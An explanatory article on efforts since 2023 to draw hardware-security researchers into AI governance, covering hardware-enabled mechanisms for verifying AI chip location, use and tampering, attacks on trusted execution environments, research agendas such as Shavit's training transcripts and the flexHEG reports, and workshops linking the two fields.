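# Efforts to recruit hardware-security researchers into AI governance

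## Hardware security research and what AI governance asks of it

Hardware security is the study of how to attack and defend chips, circuit boards and firmware (the software built into a device), including against people with physical access to the device. AI governance is the set of rules and institutions through which governments, companies and others make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Since 2023, think tanks, philanthropic funders and AI governance researchers have tried to interest hardware-security specialists in a problem that needs both fields. The problem is how to let an outsider check where an AI chip is, what its owner is using it for and whether anyone has tampered with it, even when the owner doesn't want it checked.

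A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of an AI chip, or of the equipment or software around it, that helps verify or enforce a rule about how the chip is used. HEMs are part of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI.

### What hardware-security researchers do

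Much of the field's recent work concerns cloud computing, where customers run programs on someone else's machines. Chipmakers sell these customers a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operator never holds. It can also issue an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about a device's identity or what it is running. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature remotely before trusting the machine.

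Nvidia has extended this arrangement from the central processor to its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the system encrypts the links between the chips, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestations pass verification. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the TEE, notes that an attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not whether that code is correct.

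A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used under $1,000 of second-hand equipment to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys on which Intel's attestations rely. They could then pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads without protection. The attack affects the GPU because the protected virtual machine on the central processor has the privileges needed to configure the GPU, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains. The attacker must also compromise the operating system, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), but that is a small obstacle for someone who owns the machine.

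Other attacks use a side channel instead of accessing the protected data directly. A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as power draw or timing, that reveals something about the computation.

For a defence, take the tamper-evident enclosure, a casing that shows, or reacts to, any attempt to open it or reach the electronics inside. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a 2018 design by Immler and colleagues. No two casings come out of the factory quite alike, and the device derives a cryptographic key from the small electrical differences. It encrypts its secrets with that key. If someone breaches the casing, its properties change, the device can no longer derive the key, and the secrets stay locked. This works without a battery, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power first. While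 the device is running, the same circuitry watches for a breach and deletes the key if it finds one. (O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-evident" more narrowly, as protections that let an inspector notice an attack, and use "tamper-respondent" for measures that react to one, but they call this design tamper-evident too.)

Researchers publish hardware security work mainly at refereed conferences. One of these, the USENIX Security Symposium, covers all of computer security, including hardware. Its reviewers judge papers on originality, relevance, scientific rigour, correctness and clarity, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). Authors must submit finished work with their code and data, or explain why they cannot share them. The symposium accepts a paper only if its authors publish whatever code and data they can.

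Two other venues are more specialised. The conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES) takes papers on side channels, tampering and TEEs, among other topics, and publishes them in a journal. According to IACR's call for papers, *CHES 2026*, at least three members of the editorial board review each submission without knowing who wrote it. Under the rules in IACR's *TCHES 2026 Artifacts*, a separate committee awards a badge to a paper if its code and data are available, and another if these work as expected from the paper. The IEEE International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST) accepts only unpublished work, also under double-blind review. Its 2026 call lists "security of AI chips" among the hot topics.

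These three venues are open to papers on the subject that present a new result. USENIX Security and CHES also accept papers that organise existing knowledge, but both require more than a summary. A list of promising mechanisms and open questions would be hard to publish at any of the three.

### Why rules on AI chips need them

Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but chips are physical objects that a regulator can in principle count, and few companies can make the advanced ones. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all chips unaffected.

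The United States already restricts exports of such chips, and O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence of large-scale diversion to the countries under control. A seller who ships a chip to a permitted country has little means of knowing where it is a year later. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* adds a more distant use. If the United States and China wanted a treaty to avoid an AI arms race, each would need to verify the other's compliance. (A request for proposals, or RFP, is a funder's public invitation to apply for grants on a stated subject.)

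In both cases, the person with the strongest motive to defeat the check has physical access to the chip. Commercial chip security mostly assumes that person is not an attacker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD designed its TEE on the premise that whoever houses the machine will refrain from invasive attacks on the silicon. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that when the Georgia Tech and Purdue team told AMD about their attack, AMD replied that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is defensible for cloud customers, since a large cloud company has a reputation to lose and guards its data centres. But an export-control agency can't rely on the same assumption when it suspects the company running the data centre.

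O'Gara and colleagues describe a new paradigm in which the users themselves could be the attackers, which somewhat overstates the novelty. Companies have defended devices against their owners before. Longview mentions that Apple designs iPhone hardware to stop owners from installing apps from outside its store, and that Nvidia has limited how well some of its gaming chips mine cryptocurrency. The combination of high stakes and high-power hardware is less familiar. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers that use very little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat. A casing that keeps out a drill also tends to trap heat, and cooling the chip without weakening the casing is a research problem that people working on bank cards had little reason to solve.

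Governance mechanisms also need to limit what they reveal. An export-control check has to establish which country a chip is in, but Longview wants it to keep the exact address private. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption, and O'Gara and colleagues expect researchers to be sceptical of anything that resembles the Clipper chip.

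### Four mechanisms

Governance researchers and funders most often ask for four things.

Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. Servers in known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and each server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server, measured along the cable. Combining estimates from several servers narrows the area. An owner can easily delay the replies, but this only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as suspicious. Faster replies are a greater worry, because if the regulator calculates distances from ordinary internet routes, a faster private line or satellite link could make the chip look closer than it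 is.

Offline licensing would make a chip's full performance depend on a licence that runs out. A meter on the chip tracks its use, for example by counting clock cycles. Once the chip has used up the licensed amount, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence cryptographically signed by the issuer. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or share it among machines. Intel already sells a similar scheme, On Demand, in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they have bought.

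Interconnect verification checks how many chips work together. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so a regulator can learn about the scale of the work by checking those links. One version fixes a set of chips at the factory and permits fast communication only within that set. Another caps the number of other chips each chip can communicate with, and only an authorised body can raise the cap. Owners might evade either limit by splitting the training across several clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that better methods for training over slow connections would make this easier.

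Workload attestation would let an owner make checkable claims about the computation itself. The simplest claim is the total number of operations used to train a model. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and chips with secure meters could sign their share of that total. Harder forms of attestation would distinguish training a model from running it, or show that a dataset leaves out certain material. The total is accurate only if it includes every chip used, which is one reason to want interconnect verification as well. Side channels, usually studied as a tool for attackers, could also help with inspection. Longview wants sensors that measure power draw or heat to estimate what a machine is doing.

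These mechanisms all fail if a device's owner can copy or alter the secrets or measurements inside it. In location verification, for example, an owner who can read a chip's private key can load it onto another chip in an approved country and have that chip answer the servers. This is why results such as the extraction of attestation keys matter to AI governance as well as to cloud customers. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would place a secure processor inside a tamper-protected enclosure and have it check an AI chip's work against rules that can be updated. It would also fail if the owner could get past the enclosure's protections.

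### Minimal, covert and overt adversaries

How secure the hardware needs to be depends on who is attacking it. Funders have used a classification from a January 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A minimal adversary, such as a typical private company, spends little on attacks and is keen to avoid discovery. A covert adversary will spend substantial sums to break the rules, but only if it expects to go undetected. An overt adversary spends heavily and doesn't care whether it is discovered.

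Longview calls the covert adversary the "sweet spot" for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). It believes that regulators can verify the behaviour of minimal adversaries without HEMs, and that HEMs probably cannot stop overt ones. A high enough chance of detection can deter a covert adversary even if the HEM is breakable.

This relaxes the security requirement less than it may seem to, because a government that has signed a treaty and wants to appear to keep it is a covert adversary with a state's budget and laboratories. Deterrence also depends on detection. A tamper-evident seal achieves nothing unless an inspector checks it or the device can report tampering itself, so Longview expects data-centre inspections and diplomatic consequences to provide part of the deterrence.

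### Four kinds of output

Efforts to recruit researchers have produced publications of very different kinds, and a bare count of them would mislead.

| Kind of output | What it contains | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed hardware paper | A full paper with a new hardware design, measurement or security test | Referees of a conference or journal |
| Workshop paper | A shorter paper, often on early results | Referees of a workshop attached to a conference, usually more lightly |
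| Preprint or prototype report with measurements | New results that the authors have made public before, or without, peer review | Possibly nobody outside the team |
| Agenda or policy paper | Mechanisms, open questions or recommendations, with no new design, prototype or measurement | Varies, and sometimes referees |

The difference matters because the value of a HEM depends on what it costs to defeat, and someone has to measure that. Earlier research put the cost of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than a hundredth of that. An official relying on the older figure would have thought the attack too expensive for a small smuggler, and more reading would not have corrected the mistake.

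*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* is peer-reviewed, but it is still an agenda paper, and what the referees approved was a set of open questions. These include verifying chip location, verifying workloads, and anti-tamper hardware. Reuel and colleagues state that many of the tools they discuss are hypothetical, and they don't claim that anyone can build them. The paper may well have done more to attract people to the field than a measurement would have.

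### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **2023:** Shavit's paper on "training transcripts".
- **January 2024:** the CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, and a report by Kulp and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation.
- **2024:** the first preprint of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, with the reviewed version dated 2025.
- **August 2024:** a workshop for researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy.
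- **2024–2025:** grant rounds by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and by Longview Philanthropy, the latter open until 6 June 2025.
- **2025:** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the report of the August 2024 workshop.
- **May 2026:** HOST, the hardware-security field's own conference, with the security of AI chips among its hot topics.

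## Reports and open-problem lists addressed to technical researchers

The cheapest way to recruit a specialist is to publish a research problem and hope the right person reads it. Someone with a policy aim but no laboratory works out what the hardware would have to do for the policy to succeed, and publishes that as a technical problem. A reader who takes it up gets a problem that may matter a great deal and that few others are working on. The author is asking for months or years of the reader's time, usually without offering money or equipment.

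A report or open-problem list can recruit specialists only if its questions are narrow enough for them to start working on. The agendas published since 2023 vary widely in this respect, and some of their most precise questions are for machine-learning researchers or cryptographers rather than hardware-security researchers.

### Shavit's training transcripts

One of the earliest papers of this kind is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University. Chinchilla is a language model. The paper gives a rough design for a system that would let a government check whether a company or another government had trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules, without seeing confidential data or code. It also lists a set of open problems that, if solved, would be enough to make the system work.

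In the design, firmware on each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps a "training transcript" for every model, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints, and ask the owner for a transcript that would produce each one. Governments also track who owns which chips, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

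Shavit worked out how many chips the inspectors would need to visit. Suppose a forbidden training run uses a fraction *q* of the owner's chips, and each of those chips has a probability *w* of having saved a fingerprint from it. One random inspection then catches the run with probability *qw*, and *s* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *qw*)<sup>*s*</sup>. To catch it with probability *p*, the inspectors need

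*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *qw*)

inspections per period. (His full formula also covers runs that last for several periods.)

Shavit estimated how many chip inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days, if chips save a fingerprint every ten days on average. For an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 771 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which is about thirty times smaller, would take about 24,300. He also made an estimate for the whole world, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as the H100. Catching the larger run would then take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can handle 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

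These figures assume that the owner can't explain away a fingerprint with a false transcript, a problem Shavit left open. Computer scientists had already studied a similar problem, called proof of learning. In a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues, the checker picks pairs of saved copies of a model, reruns the training between them, and sees whether the result is close enough to the second copy. Researchers later found ways to fool this check. Shavit's version is harder because the cheater he considers knows the genuine transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than the original training took.

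He defined the problem formally. A protocol is *J*-efficient and *F*-hard if the check takes at most time *J* and no forger working for less than time *F* can produce a substantially different transcript that passes with probability above a set threshold. A researcher could start work from that definition, but the problem would better suit someone from machine learning or cryptography than someone from hardware security.

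Shavit mostly treated hardware security as a list of features for chipmakers to supply. Chips would need an unalterable ID, firmware that runs only if the chipmaker has signed it, and keys that side-channel attacks can't steal. He acknowledged that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, so he proposed inspecting the chips, arguing that most physical attacks damage them in ways that are nearly impossible to hide.

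Testing whether that holds for a modern data-centre chip would be a good experiment for a hardware-security laboratory. The closest item on Shavit's list of next steps is a suggestion that companies practise chip inspections with nonprofits and governments. The only item he addressed to researchers is about better ways to spot forged transcripts.

### The CNAS and RAND reports

Two American research organisations published reports on rules enforced by chips in January 2024, within ten days of each other. One was CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. Aarne and Fist also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* with Reuel and colleagues. That paper lists Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Fist at the Institute for Progress and CNAS, all of which are policy organisations.

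CNAS argued that export controls on AI chips hurt American firms and are hard to enforce, and that the chips could handle part of the enforcement. It outlined a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date, and that could also require a current licence for that chip. Firms such as AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary functions. The commercial versions are weak against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms could fix this with 18 months to four years of work. Tamper-evidence would come first, for places inspectors can visit, with stronger protection in later generations of chips.

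The recommendations are for US policymakers, and CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the research. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help find funding for work outside the companies, such as research on enclosures for high-end chips by academic and commercial hardware-security labs. Academics could also compete for a public prize that CNAS proposed for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips already on sale.

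The prize is the more natural way to attract hardware-security researchers, since many of them already look for vulnerabilities. However, both ideas needed the US government to act first. A professor who read the report in January 2024 would have found a plausible research topic but no call for proposals.

RAND's 81-page working paper had seven authors. The lead author, Gabriel Kulp, has a master's degree in computer science and was working towards a PhD in AI, according to *Gabriel Kulp*, his profile at the research training programme MATS. The second author, Daniel Gonzales, is a physicist by training whose fields include cybersecurity, electronic warfare and the supply chain for advanced microchips, according to his RAND profile, *Daniel Gonzales*. The team's background is closer to hardware than a typical policy group's, although neither profile describes a career spent attacking or securing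 chips.

According to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and colleagues discussed two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips. Their subtitle indicates that the aim was to exempt chips that would otherwise fall under export controls, which gives chipmakers a commercial reason to care. They covered the threats a mechanism might face, how an attacker might compromise it, and what could counter each attack. Hardware-security researchers organize their own papers in much the same way, so this is a more familiar starting point for them than a list of policy options.

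Chris Rohlf (2024) replied within three months in a post on his website. He recommended both reports but explained why he expected the technology to be difficult and expensive, comparing it to digital rights management, the software locks that stop people from copying films. He also doubted the premise that larger models are more dangerous, which he thought people mostly assume and rarely show.

Rohlf's most useful point is that the cost of defeating a mechanism should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip runs the same firmware and the firmware has a memory bug, an attacker who finds the bug once can unlock all of them. If each chip instead derives its own key from tiny manufacturing differences, the attacker may have to take every chip apart separately. An experimenter could therefore measure the cost of breaking the hundredth chip as well as the first. Rohlf's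 own contribution was an argument, which he ended with further questions for policymakers and engineers.

### The grid in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*

Six months after the CNAS and RAND reports, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* appeared as a preprint. It has 33 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, and none lists a chipmaker as an affiliation. Reuel and colleagues wrote it for technical researchers who want to contribute to AI governance and for people who want to fund them.

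*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* arranges its problems in a grid of capacities and targets. Capacities are things that somebody governing AI would want to be able to do: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning goals into technical requirements) and ecosystem monitoring. Targets are the parts of an AI system to which a capacity applies: data, compute (the chips and other computing resources), models and algorithms, and deployment. Each of the first four capacities is paired with each of the four targets, which gives sixteen cells. The last two capacities apply to all targets together.

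The paper introduces each problem area with a policy motivation, then lists open problems. It gives example research questions for each group of areas and includes a guide that recommends parts of the paper to readers based on their training. Below are the entries for compute and the readers the guide recommends them to.

| Capacity | Problem area | Recommended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Which chips and clusters are suited to training AI | Machine-learning theory, hardware |
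| Assessment | Classifying workloads | Machine-learning theory, cryptography, hardware |
| Access | Providing compute resources | Machine-learning theory, cryptography, hardware, software |
| Verification | Verifying chip location | Cryptography, hardware |
| Verification | Verifying workloads | Machine-learning theory, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware, software |
| Security | Hardware mechanisms for AI security | Cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware, software |
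| Security | Anti-tamper hardware | Hardware |
| Security | Enforcing limits on the use of compute | Cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware |

The guide recommends all eight areas to hardware engineers, and three others, including preventing model theft. Anti-tamper hardware is the only one of the eight that it recommends to hardware engineers alone.

In their entry on chip specifications, Reuel and colleagues ask which properties best indicate that a chip is suited to AI rather than to other scientific or business uses. They mention throughput, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links between chips. The question follows from a problem with the US export rules of October 2022, which restricted chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia's A800 complied but could still do complex AI work, and it sold well in China until the US tightened the rules a year later. Engineers could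 answer the question with benchmarks, and regulators could use the results to revise the rules again.

Workload classification draws more on hardware security. One example question is whether an outsider could use patterns in how busy the processor is to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model, and work unrelated to AI. Reuel and colleagues want a method that doesn't expose the customer's business and still works when customers add noise or split a job among several cloud accounts. Side-channel researchers have the right skills for this, though here the machine's user would be trying to obscure the signal.

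### From a policy aim to an experiment

Most entries still leave a specialist with much to do before laboratory work can begin. One entry, for example, is hardware mechanisms for AI security, and one such mechanism is a TEE on an AI chip. The policy aim could be the one in CNAS's report, to let a developer prove how much computation went into a training run without revealing sensitive details. CNAS relies on the TEE to stop the chip's owner from faking the reported amount, so the policy depends on the technical claim that the owner can't make the TEE sign a false statement.

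Nobody can test the claim in that form, because an attacker with enough money can break almost any device. A testable version has to specify the attacker and the budget. For example, could an owner with full physical access, $10,000 of second-hand equipment and three months make a current AI chip attest to a computation it never ran?

The experimenters would buy or borrow the chip and a server for it. They would choose a point of attack, such as the memory traffic, the power supply or the firmware, and try to extract the signing key or change what the chip measures before it signs. To confirm success, they could check whether a forged attestation passes the ordinary verification service. A regulator would want to know what the attack cost, how long it took, and whether it left marks an inspector could find. The same study should address Rohlf's question about the hundredth chip. A failed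 attack would be harder to use as a result, because a better team might still succeed.

*TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, later reported an experiment much like this one. That attack went through the memory of the server's main processor, so its figure of under $1,000 isn't the cost of attacking the AI chip itself. The difference may not matter to an export-control official while the cheap attack still works, but a designer trying to prevent that attack would need both figures.

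Cloud customers rely on the same TEEs, so researchers had commercial reasons to attack them before anyone proposed using them for AI governance. This result should therefore not be credited to the open-problem list, though the list helps explain why the result also matters to people working on AI governance.

### The flexHEG reports

The work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees began with an ambitious design, originally conceived by David Dalrymple. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in August 2024. It listed Dalrymple and co-author Nora Ammann as affiliated with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, published in 2025. The people asking the questions were therefore much closer to a source of research funding than the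 authors at CNAS were.

A short memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), gives the policy reasoning. It argues that governments can impose safety rules only if they are sure that no credible effort would get round them. Rival states have no third party they all trust to check compliance, so the memo proposes that a device do it.

The device has two main components, a secure processor and an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor, block or encrypt any data and instructions that go in or out. It can also sign statements about what the chip has done. The enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to get in, the device wipes its secrets, including the signing key, so a compromised device can no longer produce valid signed statements.

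Much of the design concerns who controls the rules. The processor accepts new firmware only if a set number of the authorised parties have signed it, so no government could change the rules alone. It might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrives. Owners could then have to accept ever more intrusive rules to keep their chips running. As one remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanently approved set of minimal rules, such as a limit on cluster size, that owners could always return to.

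The design became less drastic within a year. In the interim report, an attempt to tamper would also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of the 2025 series, made this optional. It also allowed several AI chips to share one enclosure, and presented enforcement as something the parties could choose to add to verification. The tamper detector would be separate from the processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An appendix discusses feasibility problems with the original vision.

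The authors were confident that some version could be built, but less sure how secure it would be. In 2024, their main uncertainty was whether the hardware could be secure enough without reducing the chip's performance for its price too much. That is a question for engineers, and the cooling problem is part of it. In 2025, they added that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

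Part II of the *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* series covers the technical options, and Petrie and colleagues recommend it to people who might fund or join the work. Part III (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses uses in international security and is mainly for policymakers.

While the interim report was being written, a separate effort was under way to build a proof of concept, which the earlier agendas lacked. It would use off-the-shelf parts with open-source hardware and software, and would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. The prototype wasn't meant to meet the full security requirements. Its builders wanted to give other researchers something to improve on, and hardware-security researchers can learn more by attacking a weak device than by reading about a more secure design.

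Appeals to policymakers continued alongside this work. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* again discussed the difficulty of aiming export controls at the right chips. Ammann and Dalrymple wrote an essay for the Institute for Progress. In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues published another report. Baker has a master's degree in computer science and works at RAND on export controls and the verification of international agreements, according to MATS's *Mauricio Baker*.

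### Who took up the problems

A citation is weak evidence that an agenda recruited anybody, because it may come from someone else who is also describing the problem. For example, Reuel and colleagues cite Shavit when explaining why classifying workloads would be useful, and O'Gara and colleagues cite the RAND report in their own survey of mechanisms and open challenges.

The clearest example of a paper that answers a listed question concerns Shavit's transcripts. In July 2023, about four months after his agenda, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which CNAS cites as a way to prove which dataset a developer used. The paper made progress on the problem, but Shavit had listed that problem himself, and it came from the machine-learning side of his design.

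CNAS suggested that a firmware update could add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* set out a minimal version that existing chips might support within a year, if they have certain fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a sophisticated physical attack may need to defeat only a single point in firmware designs, including an earlier one by the same authors. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each of which independently checks that the owner has permission to use the chip.

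This is close to the cycle Shavit had hoped for, in which people respond to a specific proposal with criticism and counter-proposals. These are new designs, so they go further than an agenda paper. The next step would be for someone with no stake in the designs to try to break one.

It isn't clear how many independent hardware-security groups have taken up a problem because they found it on one of these lists. Researchers might answer a listed question in a paper on GPU side channels or tamper-evident casings without having seen the list. Others might cite the list in their introduction because a reviewer or funder likes to see a practical use. Researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose a topic, so these cases are hard to tell apart.

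Several people contributed to more than one agenda, so the number of agendas overstates how many people were independently asking for help. Aarne worked on the CNAS report, the open-problem list and the flexHEG reports. Fist worked on the first two, and Lennart Heim worked on the RAND report and the open-problem list. Baker also contributed to the list before his 2025 report. Shavit thanked Fist, Heim and Baker for comments in 2023, and Petrie and colleagues thanked Kulp in 2025.

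At least one of these people has since moved towards laboratory work. Kulp now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a nonprofit that studies how to secure AI data centres, and supervises trainees through MATS. According to MATS's later page on his research projects, *Gabriel Kulp*, the trainees work with a data-centre GPU that has an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. They can compare the sensor readings with the code running at that moment, as workload classification requires. MATS also links to a September 2026 preprint on detecting workloads.

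## Workshops that brought hardware-security academics and AI policy researchers together

At a workshop, a professor who has read a list of open problems can ask the people who wrote it which attacker they have in mind and how much that attacker can spend. They can also learn from her which of their questions a laboratory could answer. Attending requires little commitment, since a workshop takes only a few days.

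The main meetings since 2022 differ a good deal in who came and in what the organisers wanted from them.

| Meeting | Organiser | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, August 2022 | Computing Community Consortium | Experts in hardware and software security, economics and government policy | Improve the design and uptake of hardware protections | Report with five recommendations |
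| Online, April 2024 | RAND | 13 experts from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government | Discuss four hardware mechanisms | Proceedings |
| August 2024 | Center for AI Safety | Researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy | Explore hardware for verifying AI development | Agenda paper with ten authors |
| Shonan, Japan, September 2026 (as planned) | Two hardware-security academics from the August 2024 group, and a third researcher | Hardware-security researchers | Discuss uses of AI in hardware security | Report planned |
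| Berkeley, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits | Prepare ways to verify international AI agreements | Outline design and plans for demonstrations |

### A workshop on the field's own problems

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association in the United States, held a workshop in Washington on 24 and 25 August 2022, two years before the Center for AI Safety's workshop. Simha Sethumadhavan and Tim Sherwood led it. Hardware-security academics met economists and policy experts there to discuss a problem in the academics' own field.

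Their subject was "mechanism design", a branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. ("Mechanism" has a different meaning in "hardware-enabled mechanism".) Hunter (2023), in *CCC Releases Mechanism Design for Improving Hardware Security Workshop Report*, gives as background the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which exploited weaknesses in processor design. Participants considered how to motivate chip designers, system assemblers, and users to build secure systems and keep them secure. Their recommendations included laying scientific foundations for work that combines incentives with technology, and considering hardware security while a new technology is still in development.

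Hunter doesn't mention AI governance, but the question of incentives applies there too and is harder to answer. A more secure processor better protects the buyer's own data, while an AI chip with offline licensing may one day stop running at full speed. Customers are unlikely to ask for offline licensing, so the chipmaker needs some other reason to include it.

O'Gara and colleagues later suggested two reasons. The first is that governments might loosen export controls in return, as in RAND's report, though O'Gara and colleagues concede that regulators would need extremely high confidence before doing so. The second is that chipmakers could enforce their own terms of sale. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips and connected them to train AI models, which breaches Nvidia's terms, and Nvidia might want to stop this.

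### RAND's online workshop

RAND held its virtual workshop in April 2024, three months after it published its report on rules enforced by chips. Thirteen experts from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government discussed four mechanisms. RAND published a record of the discussion as "proceedings", a word that hardware-security conferences use for a volume of refereed papers.

People from chip companies know how much a design change would cost and how long it would take, which few policy researchers can work out for themselves. But the list of sectors doesn't include universities, so this looks more like consulting industry than trying to recruit researchers.

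### Who came in August 2024

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, organised the interdisciplinary workshop that led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a paper by O'Gara and colleagues. The paper names the organiser but doesn't say who paid for the workshop.

Six of the paper's ten authors were hardware-security academics: Vincent Immler of Oregon State University, Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, Kanad Basu of the University of Texas at Dallas, Shivam Bhasin of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Stjepan Picek of Radboud University in the Netherlands, and Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland. The other four were Aidan O'Gara, a doctoral student at Oxford; Gabriel Kulp of RAND and Oregon State; Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety; and James Petrie of the Future of Life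 Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

The authors also thank ten participants who couldn't help with the writing. At least four of these work on hardware security: Sethumadhavan, who had co-led the CCC workshop, Daniel Holcomb, Patrick Schaumont and Berk Sunar. Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who co-wrote the CNAS report, also attended. So at least half of the twenty people named were hardware-security researchers. None of the ten authors lists a chipmaker as an affiliation.

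These academics had already published relevant work before the workshop got them to think about AI chips. Immler's 2018 paper on the casing that generates its own key appeared at HOST. Bhasin and Picek co-wrote a 2019 USENIX Security paper on working out a neural network's design from a device's electromagnetic emissions. Schaumont co-wrote a paper for the CHES journal on detecting tampering through changes in a system's electrical impedance. O'Gara and colleagues cite all three papers.

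The academics may have had a practical reason to come too, since such meetings could introduce them to people with money for research. By the time the paper appeared, O'Gara was also an AI programme officer at Longview Philanthropy. In its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview offered to pay for workshops connecting experts and funders from hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government, which it called "fields that don't typically interact". Oregon State later appeared among the recipients of grants for this kind of work.

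### How an owner might defeat the mechanisms

The paper covers location verification, offline licensing, limits on how chips connect, and reports on what they compute. For each, O'Gara and colleagues describe how the mechanism might work, how a chip's owner might attack it, and which questions remain open.

One of the attacks gets around the limits on connections. A developer can train a single model on several clusters by giving each cluster a copy of the model and a different share of the data. The clusters have to exchange only averaged gradients, the numbers used to adjust each copy. An owner who breaks the protections on a few chips could use them to pass these gradients between clusters that the regulator believes are separate, leaving all the other chips unchanged.

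This is a problem for Rohlf's test, which requires the cost of an attack to rise with the number of chips. Giving each chip its own key would help much less here, because the owner needs to defeat only the few chips that form the bridge.

An owner could also get around the limits by avoiding the fast links between AI chips and sending the data over PCIe, the slower connection between the chips and the server's main processor. This would probably slow training, and designers might be able to slow it further by adding a delay to the PCIe connection.

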